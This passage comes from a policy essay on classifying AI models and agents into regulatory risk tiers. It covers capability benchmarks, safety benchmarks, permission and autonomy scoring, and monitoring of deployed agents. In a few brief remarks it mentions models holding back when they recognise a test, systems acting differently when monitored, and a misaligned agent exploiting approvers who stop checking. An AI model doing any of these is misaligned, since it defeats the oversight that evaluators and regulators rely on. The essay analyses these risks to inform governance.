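One of those 19 was DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on MATH-level-5, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57%. This is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their table as a proof of concept, acknowledge the DeepSeek fault and warn that there may be others. The DeepSeek fault shows that a badly run test can put a capable model in a low tier. A capable model can also end up there if it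 recognises that it is being tested and holds back.

The ranking changed little when benchmarks were removed one at a time. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. At 0.91, fewer than 5% of all pairs of models change order. Even with only two benchmarks left, the lowest value was 0.80.

A stable ranking is less helpful for models near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have matched it with two more percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The choice of reference model matters even more. If o1-preview had been the reference instead of GPT-4o, only two of the 33 models would have been in the top tier.

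### A cut-off that has to move

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the cut-off has to rise as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. The index that Epoch AI publishes, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, shows how quickly a fixed reference becomes outdated. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and by March 2026 at least five newer models had passed it. (Whether such an index also tracks a particular danger, such as hacking ability, is a separate question.)

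Benchmarks also become outdated. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval could no longer distinguish between the leading models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and more than half of the 138 audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

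A moving cut-off keeps the top tier small enough to supervise, but it can move a model down a tier when the model hasn't changed. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after ten better models appear. As with compute, a moving cut-off suits a regulator looking for new and poorly understood abilities, while a fixed one is better for a known danger.

### Measuring ability on an absolute scale

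Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), offers such a scale, but for deciding which models count as general-purpose. Providers of those models have duties under the AI Act even when the models are not in the systemic-risk tier.

They would test four areas of ability that they take from psychology:

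- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) rates each question by how much of each ability it demands. It does this instead of averaging accuracy across benchmarks, because a score of 70% means different things on an easy benchmark and a hard one. A language model assigns the ratings using a written rubric, and the ADeLe dataset contains more than 16,000 rated questions.

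A model's level in an area is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. To calculate the level for logic, for example, ADeLe leaves out any question that demands more of another ability than of logic, so that a model doesn't lose marks for logic because it failed to understand a difficult text. Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. They would have to extrapolate for the hardest questions, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would mean testing about 100,000 people.

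Averaged over the four areas, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 5.33. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 scored 4.13, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.73. The Llama model has almost 30 times as many parameters, so ranking the two by size would have put them in the wrong order.

The number of models that qualify again depends heavily on the threshold. Eight of the 15 models in the study averaged at least 3.5, four averaged at least 4.0 and only one reached 4.5. Burden and colleagues favour an intermediate value such as 4.0, which they think matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose. They name GPT-4o as an example, but its average is just below 4.0. They also consider requiring a model to pass in only three of the four areas, so that a single weakness would not exclude it.

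ADeLe takes more work to set up than Hobbhahn and colleagues' method. But with ADeLe, a regulator can replace old questions with new ones and keep the same scale, whereas a principal component has to be recalculated whenever the benchmarks change.

### Adding a test of safety

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but not whether it will help a user who asks for something dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that uses both capability and safety benchmarks to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The safety benchmarks would cover the four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

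Vanschoren would also test in two stages. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for high-risk domains such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed safety tests. Vanschoren considers the existing tests for cybersecurity quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

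The proposal doesn't specify how the two triggers combine, and the choice greatly affects how many agents are flagged. Suppose that, in the register of 1,000 agents, a capability test of the underlying models flags 500 agents, including 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. A safety test flags 150 agents, including 12 dangerous ones. Both tests flag 100 of the same agents, including 10 dangerous ones.

| Rule for the top tier | Agents flagged | Dangerous agents flagged | Dangerous share | Dangerous agents missed |
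|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Fails either test | 550 | 17 | 3.1% | 3 |

An agent "fails" the capability test here if it scores above the cut-off. Flagging only agents that fail both tests gives inspectors a short list but misses half the dangerous agents. Flagging agents that fail either test misses only three dangerous ones but puts more than half the register on the list.

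The two-stage design also conflicts with Vanschoren's reason for adding safety tests, which is to catch models that are unremarkable in general but dangerous in one respect. A model with low general scores would usually skip the detailed safety tests. The model in the toy example that programs well would be exempt from a hacking test unless its provider intended it for a high-risk domain or the quick checks flagged a problem. A short first-stage test for each of the four risks would close this gap, if someone can make such tests cheap enough.

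### How AILuminate grades a chat system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI. It tests chat systems for twelve hazards, including help with violent crime, advice that encourages self-harm, hate speech, privacy violations and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons has written 24,000 prompts per language, and it publishes half for practice and hides the other half for the official test. Developers get no advance access to the hidden prompts or to the model that judges the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

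A group of specially tuned models flags answers that break the rules. MLCommons then compares the system's number of unsafe answers with that of a reference, which it builds from two small open models that did well on the benchmark. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 2% of the 12,000 hidden prompts, or 240, the grades would be as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
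| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

The first four grades are relative to a reference, and only Excellent has a fixed standard. "Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small model of the time. If MLCommons switched to a reference that gave half as many unsafe answers, a system with 200 unsafe answers would fall from Good to Fair without having changed.

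MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems in English, all built on models from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. The current version, Safety v1.0, covers English and French, while the Chinese version is still at v0.5.

Two Mistral models appear twice in the list, graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. A safety test can therefore measure a deployed system together with its safeguards, which a measure of training compute cannot do.

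The grades also order the models differently from a capability score. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, received a grade of Very Good, while GPT-4o received Good. Their capability scores in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table were −1.93 for Gemma and 0.99 for GPT-4o. This supports Vanschoren's case for using both kinds of test, since each measures something the other misses.

However, AILuminate covers a narrow part of what deployed systems do. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so it can't detect harms that build up over a long conversation. The prompts represent users with little or moderate knowledge, not expert attackers. The benchmark also grades only the text of an answer, which makes it a poor guide to agents that send emails or change files. A separate jailbreak benchmark measures how much a system's safety drops when a user tries to get past its refusals, but it is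 still a v0.5 draft.

MLCommons (2026) plans to turn the results into a risk label for non-specialist buyers and managers. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which both have models among the 15. Still, a shared test has a clear advantage over each company's own. OpenAI warns in its August update on GPT-5.6 that safety scores from earlier system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. If one company's scores aren't comparable over time, a regulator can hardly use such scores to compare companies.

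### How companies set thresholds by domain

A general score can miss a model that is dangerous in only one domain, as the toy example showed. AI companies avoid this by giving a model a separate level in each domain of risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability in a domain if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

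In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a launch. In August it said it could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. A model in the most serious tier can thus still reach customers, with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

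Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgement can be correct, since a model can help a capable group without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But the classification depends heavily on how the threshold is worded and who interprets it.

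These thresholds are more closely related to the harm in question than an average of school-like tests is, and they come with particular safeguards. They are also harder for outsiders to verify. The company sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, often when a higher tier would delay a product. Vanschoren notes that the companies' frameworks lack common standards. As a result, "High" at one company may not mean the same as a similar label at another.

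### Does capability limit risk?

The main objection to sorting by capability is that a capable model is not necessarily risky. Vanschoren makes this point and adds that a model below the frontier can still pose serious risks. For example, a highly capable model that summarises old newspapers on an isolated computer may be safer than a mediocre one that gives medical advice to millions of people.

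Defenders of capability tests can reply that a system's risk can't exceed the worst harm it is able to cause, however likely an accident or attack is. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, no user, jailbreak or change of deployment will make it do so, and a regulator can skip the biological safeguards for that model. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it can rule out a danger that a high score only shows to be possible.

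The reply depends on the test finding everything the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompting, tools and the other systems it works with. A model that fails a hacking test alone may pass it with a better scaffold, so the measured limit applies only to the conditions the testers tried. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal doesn't require the best possible scaffold, because it is meant only to compare models. A company testing for dangerous capabilities needs to search more thoroughly for what a model can do.

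Even a perfect capability test could put an upper limit only on harms that take skill. It works well for weapons and advanced hacking, where the attacker needs expertise that the model might supply, but badly for accidents. An agent allowed to pay invoices of up to $1 million can lose that much by misplacing a decimal point. The size of the possible loss depends on the agent's permissions, and a less capable model is more likely to make the mistake.

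## Sorting by use, permissions and human oversight

An invoice agent can lose only as much money as its permissions allow, and permissions limit other kinds of harm in a similar way. A model that summarises meeting notes can produce a misleading summary. If a company gives the same model write access to its payment system, a similar mistake can send money to the wrong account. Because both systems use the same model, they can't be distinguished by training compute or by a test of the model alone.

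Supporters of sorting by deployment look at what a system is for, what it can change and who can stop it. The firm that deploys the system decides these things, so it can know them before launch and can change them. It can't reduce the compute already used to train a model, but it can remove an agent's access to a bank account or have an employee approve each payment. Payment software can also enforce a spending limit however the agent behaves, whereas a good test score does not guarantee that the agent will stay within that limit.

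### The EU's tiers by declared use

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. Article 5 bans practices such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, or using only someone's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale, as with many medical devices and machines. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which names particular uses in eight critical areas. These include selecting job applicants and deciding whom a university admits.

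Article 50 adds transparency duties. For example, providers must tell people when they are interacting with a machine and disclose that AI generated an image or recording. Most other uses have no requirements specific to their tier.

The European Commission's first draft treated every use in Annex III as high-risk. The final text lets a provider argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider could probably claim this exemption for a tool that sorts university applications by document type, but would find it much harder to claim for one that ranks the applicants.

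### What the pyramid leaves out

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. In this picture, each system appears to belong on one level, with one set of duties. *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola's legal analysis from August 2025, argues that the picture does not match the law.

Gil Gasiola's first objection concerns "limited risk", the level for transparency duties. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk because of the ranking, but its provider must also ensure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. A company that assigned the chatbot to only one level of the pyramid could overlook one of these duties. Gil Gasiola wants each system to have exactly one risk level, so he would take the transparency duties out of the pyramid and apply them alongside it. The Act's duties for general-purpose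 models with systemic risk also apply alongside these levels.

The pyramid also omits a level that the Act creates for systems exempted from the high-risk tier under Annex III. A provider that uses this exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, according to the 2025 analysis. The provider therefore has more duties than the provider of a minimal-risk system.

Exceptions to the Act's bans could also leave some systems with no mandatory requirements, if those systems fall outside the high-risk lists. For example, the Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Gil Gasiola argues that such an exception exists because the benefits can outweigh the risk, even though the risk is still excessive. He would therefore put excepted systems straight into the high-risk tier, but the Act does not clearly require this.

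The most serious gap for a regulator is that the Act has no procedure for moving an individual unlisted system to a higher tier if it turns out to be dangerous in a particular job. A provider, by contrast, can argue that a listed system is safer than the list implies. A tier based on declared use therefore depends heavily on whether the legislators anticipated that use.

### Canada's questionnaire

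Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to sort its automated decision systems. Each answer is weighted by how much risk it adds or removes, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The points from the risk questions make up the raw impact score. A separate mitigation score covers measures such as consultation, audit trails, ways to challenge a decision and protection of personal data. The tool also shows a current score and an impact level from 1 to 4, and the level determines what the department must do.

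The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an Employment Insurance workload model that helps staff prioritize active claims. The model has a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, which puts it at level 1. Its current score equals its raw score because the tool takes 15% off the raw score only if a system earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. Limiting the reduction is sensible, because a department could otherwise offset a harmful decision with good paperwork. At level 1, the department needs no peer review, gender-based analysis or public notice.

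The questionnaire covers more of the deployment than a list of uses does. The OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and impact. Besides the general problems of adding ordinal scores, a weighted total can hide one very serious answer among many mild ones. Totals are also hard to compare over time because Canada has revised the questions, the requirements and the scoring algorithm since launch, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports. The officials in charge call the tool a work in progress.

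The EU and Canada both rely on the people responsible for a system to describe it correctly. Software can help them interpret the rules. *How Risky is my AI System?* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that predicts a system's category under the AI Act from a written description and highlights the words that influenced the prediction. The paper reports promising accuracy, and users found the highlighting helpful. But the classifier uses only the description, so if a company calls its agent an "office assistant" and omits that it pays suppliers, the prediction won't take those payments into account.

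### Weighing an agent's tools

The list of tools an agent can use is harder to misdescribe than the agent's purpose. The formula in *Recursive Governance* combines impact, autonomy and tool risk, and weights each tool by the damage it can do. Tools that read internal data score 0.5, those that read external sources score 1, those that make reversible changes score 2.5, and those that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, score 5.

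The tool score is capped at 20. One simulated agent scores 20 for its 60 read-only tools, and four tools for irreversible actions also score 20. The tool score can therefore be the same for a search agent with many tools and an agent that can empty a bank account. The difference has to be reflected in the impact score, which a business manager assigns and a senior risk officer countersigns.

The autonomy term has a larger effect. It runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Even with the highest possible impact and tool scores, an agent with an autonomy score of 1 reaches only

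0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14

which is below the 15.2 needed to leave the lowest tier. Under this formula, a promise that someone will approve every action puts any agent in the lowest tier, whatever it can do. That is reasonable only if the person really checks.

### Scoring agents from their code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess both an agent's permissions and its oversight from its source code. This costs less than running the agent and avoids the risk that it does damage during a test. The method was developed for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, and covers five attributes, each with three levels.

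| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Pre-configured tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Isolated container | Internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit | Flexible, with no limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
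| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The first two attributes describe the agent's possible impact, and the other three describe oversight. A container is a sealed-off part of a computer. It stops an agent from directly changing the machine it runs on, but the agent may still reach the internet.

Raters look for particular settings in the code. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three levels. For orchestration, raters check whether the developer has limited the number of rounds or automatic replies. For actions, they check whether the developer has switched off code execution, and give the agent the highest score if not.

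Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications, then agreed on a final score for each attribute. Five of the applications were popular projects that depend on AutoGen, and the researchers chose the other five for their significance.

To measure how consistently they had scored, they used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

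P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score, averaged over the applications. For each application, all three pairs match if all three raters agree, and one pair matches if only two agree. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would match if the raters scored at random but used each level as often as they did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement, but agreement on individual attributes varied widely. The last column below is an estimate of P, assuming the individual raters used the three levels in the same proportions as the consensus scores.

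| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa | Estimated agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

(The text of the study says that no application scored "lower" on observability, but its table of results puts five there.)

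### Why the raters disagreed about actions

The actions attribute is the most directly related to harm, because an agent does damage through its actions, but it also had the lowest kappa. This is partly because actions are harder to rate than a limit on rounds, which is a number in a known place in the code. An agent's actions may depend on tools that the developer wrote or on a second framework, so a rater has to work out what that code allows.

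The rest may be a statistical effect. Eight of the ten applications scored "higher" on actions and two scored "middle". Random scoring in those proportions would produce agreement in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, compared with 38% for orchestration. A kappa of 0.30 therefore corresponds to agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 78%, almost the same as for orchestration. With only ten applications, changing a single score can also move the kappa for actions by more than 0.1.

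The kappa is therefore weaker evidence of confusion about actions than it seems. But the attribute still does little to sort agents if nearly all of them get the top score, and the raters did not agree reliably on the exceptions.

The scale also measures how many different things an agent can do, and gives little weight to how harmful they could be. A pre-configured tool scores "middle" whether it transfers $1 million or searches the web. An agent that can run any code scores "higher", even if it runs the code in a container with no access to anything valuable. The environment score captures some of this difference, and Cihon and colleagues say future versions should account for how the attributes interact.

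Other attributes had problems too. Logs that help a developer find a bug may mean nothing to the person using the agent. An agent in a container may still be able to reach other systems through their APIs. Human oversight is hard to score when one agent in a group talks to the user and the others work unsupervised, as in two of the ten applications. Some of the ten are platforms on which customers build their own agents, so the score describes what the platform permits and may not fit any particular deployed agent.

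Even so, code inspection can reveal decisions that would not appear in a declaration. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the AutoGen default that confines code to a container, and a regulator could search many open-source projects for that change with little effort. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so a framework's developer could make many agents safer by choosing better defaults.

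### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that inspecting an agent's code doesn't show how the agent and its user work together. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

They illustrate the levels with one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

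| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things such as a password or permission for an important step |
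| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and can do very little. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has less autonomy although it could do far more damage. These examples support their claim that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, and they show why autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise treats autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which agents differ.

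Agents at different levels can also pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues point out that an L5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to an L4 agent that needs a user to click "approve" first. They also warn that users who lose interest may approve everything, and that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this. Records of live use can show how often people intervene, but they exist only after launch.

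They propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of these. To find the level, a tester would first run the agent without help. If it succeeded at enough tasks, it would count as L5. Otherwise the tester would provide approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent succeeded.

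This test partly undermines the distinction the proposal rests on. One agent may need help because its developer designed it to ask, and another because it is incompetent. The test could give both the same level, even if the incompetent agent would carry on without asking when deployed. A certificate would therefore also need evidence that the agent stops and waits for its user.

### Seven kinds of agent under ARC

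ARC, the rubric for firms that build their own agents, combines these five levels with its twelve scores for permissions, data and possible damage. By level alone, L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. A single high score puts an agent in the high tier, even if it is closely supervised.

Liu and colleagues apply ARC to a typical example of each of seven kinds of agent. Four are in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. Even a tool that only suggests how to finish a line of code is in the medium tier, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. A decision-support system averages only 1.42 out of 3 but is in the high tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

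The transaction agent shows how much a system's tier depends on who scores it. According to its description, the agent executes purchases and payments. ARC gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3 for action authority, but Liu and colleagues give this agent a 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. That score puts it in the medium tier, below the system that advises doctors. It would be in the high tier if scored according to the rubric's wording.

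Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, but they do not test how often raters agree. They probably should, since raters in the code-inspection study had their lowest kappa on the equivalent attribute. Under ARC's rule, one such disagreement can change the tier.

They also expect some readers to find the rule too restrictive. They mention software that listens to medical consultations, which Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. This is persuasive if the high tier leads to a closer look, but less so if every agent in the tier needs approval from the company's board, which ARC says may be necessary.

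### One payment agent in three versions

An agent might read suppliers' invoices, match them with purchase orders and pay them through the company's bank, asking a finance officer to approve any payment above $10,000. The officer's role is approver, so the agent is at L4. That level would count as medium under ARC, but the agent can execute transactions and use a third party's system. Each of these capabilities scores 3, so the agent is in the high tier.

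In a second version, the agent pays an invoice only when the officer tells it to. In a third, it has no access to the bank and only adds up invoices overnight, and people can intervene only by switching it off.

| Version | User's role | ARC tier | Code inspection: actions | Code inspection: human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices and asks about large ones | Approver (L4) | High | Middle | Middle |
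| Pays invoices only on command | Operator (L1) | High | Middle | Lower |
| Adds up invoices overnight | Observer (L5) | High | Middle | Higher |

The third version can do the least damage but has the highest autonomy level, L5. ARC puts all three versions in the high tier, the first two because they have access to the bank and the third because L5 is enough by itself. Code inspection gives all three the same score for actions because each uses pre-configured tools.

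None of the three schemes puts the versions in a sensible order. A regulator could do so by recording the worst action the agent can take and, separately, whether someone must approve that action first. The overnight calculator would then rank lowest for risk. The version that pays small invoices without approval would rank highest, with a limit of $10,000 on each such payment.

Suppose an inspectorate asks these two questions about the register of 1,000 agents. It finds that 120 agents can take irreversible actions, including 14 of the 20 dangerous ones. So 12% of the flagged agents are dangerous, compared with 2.3% of agents built on models above the compute threshold. It then removes the agents whose owners say that a person approves every such action. That leaves 60 agents, of which 11 (18%) are dangerous.

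The shorter list is easier to inspect, but it leaves out three dangerous agents whose approvers click "yes" without looking. The inspectorate could find them by checking a sample of the approvals. The other six dangerous agents would be missing even from the longer list, because they cannot take irreversible actions themselves. One of them might give patients wrong advice about their medication, which does harm only when a patient follows it.

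## Sorting by behaviour observed in use

An agent that gives patients wrong advice about their medication can pass every check described so far. It may run on a small model, score well on safety tests and have permission only to talk. Someone who reads enough of its conversations with patients will find the mistakes.

### The case for a tier that moves

Supporters of behavioural monitoring would set a system's tier by what it does in use, and change the tier when its behaviour changes. Compute, test scores and permissions are proxies for risk. A harm rate, such as the share of sessions in which an agent causes a loss, measures risk much more directly and reflects the whole deployed system. A regulator who knows the harm rate can set the tier without a theory of which feature makes an agent dangerous.

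Deployed systems also change after being assigned a tier. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent can alter its own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying model stays the same. Neither the model's training compute nor its old test scores would reflect the change.

Human oversight also changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. An agent whose tier depends on promised human approval may therefore have much less of it a year later.

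A more reassuring trend in the same data is that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. Anthropic may be right, but the study did not measure harm, so it can't show whether the interruptions stop harmful actions.

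Sorting by observed behaviour also means a system can move to a lower tier. The ARC rubric puts any agent with access to a third party's bank system in the high tier, however well it works. If the agent's payments have been correct for years, its owner has a reasonable claim to lighter duties, but under a tier based on permissions alone, the owner can get them only by removing the permission.

### What there is to monitor

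The US government's study of monitoring draws on three workshops in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and a review of 87 papers. In it, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds and list the obstacles practitioners report for each.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answers to check its output against |
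| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Some systems may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
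| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident logs that miss harms spread over thousands of people |

Only some of this helps to set a tier. A slow server annoys customers but rarely endangers them. The harm rate depends mostly on functionality, human factors and security, and the first obstacle in the table is the most serious obstacle to measuring that rate. To count the medication agent's mistakes, someone has to know what the correct advice was. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

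Workshop participants also wanted agreed baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without them, two companies could see the same rise in errors and only one would act on it. Developers, hosts and customers each hold part of the information about a system, and privacy law or trade secrets may stop them from sharing it. Participants saw little incentive to report incidents.

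One open question is whether monitoring should itself depend on a system's risk level. If it does, sorting by behaviour becomes circular, because systems in the low tier get little monitoring and so produce little of the evidence that could move them to a higher tier. A regulator would also have to monitor a random sample of low-tier systems closely.

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' opinions and sorted them by theme. Their list shows which obstacles worry practitioners, but they did not measure how often each one causes a monitor to fail.

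### A million tool calls

The largest dataset on deployed agents comes from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build products on Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running code or sending a message. Claude rated every call for risk from 1 to 10, where 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 that it could do substantial harm. It rated autonomy on a similar scale. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores.

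The vast majority of calls were low-risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Calls that built hidden ways to steal API keys had the highest risk score among the published examples, at 6.0.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% looked like irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in this sample.

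These figures describe individual calls, but a regulator has to classify agents. Anthropic had no reliable way to group calls from the same agent into sessions, so it could not detect dangerous sequences of calls. For example, an agent that opens a customer list, compresses it and uploads it to an outside server makes three calls, each of which may look ordinary.

Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It doesn't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. This is worse for tiering than ordinary noise, because a company that attacks its own agent to find weaknesses would look more dangerous than a company that never tests.

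The figure for human involvement may be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates as an upper bound. But some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

Averaging can also hide rare high scores. If 990 calls in a cluster score 1 and ten score 10, the cluster averages 1.09 and looks harmless. To protect privacy, Anthropic also drops clusters with too few calls or customers, which could easily include a rare, dangerous use. Anthropic describes the scores as useful for comparing actions with each other, not as precise measurements, so a threshold of 5 would have no fixed meaning.

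The study is good evidence about where agents work and which kinds of use deserve a closer look. Placing a particular agent in a tier requires records of whole sessions, which usually only the company that runs the agent has. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish only because it owns the product.

### From a record to an alarm

Once a company has session records, it needs a rule for when a change in behaviour is large enough to change the tier. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a running average of the system's risk:

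running risk at step t = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) ÷ t

Each R is the expected loss at one step. If a harmful session counts as a loss of 1 and any other session as 0, the running risk is the average harm rate since monitoring began. It is too high when it exceeds R₀ + ε, where R₀ is the risk under conditions where the system is known to work well and ε is the increase the regulator will tolerate.

Nobody observes these risks directly, so the monitor works with cautious estimates. It raises an alarm when

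Lₜ > U₀ + ε

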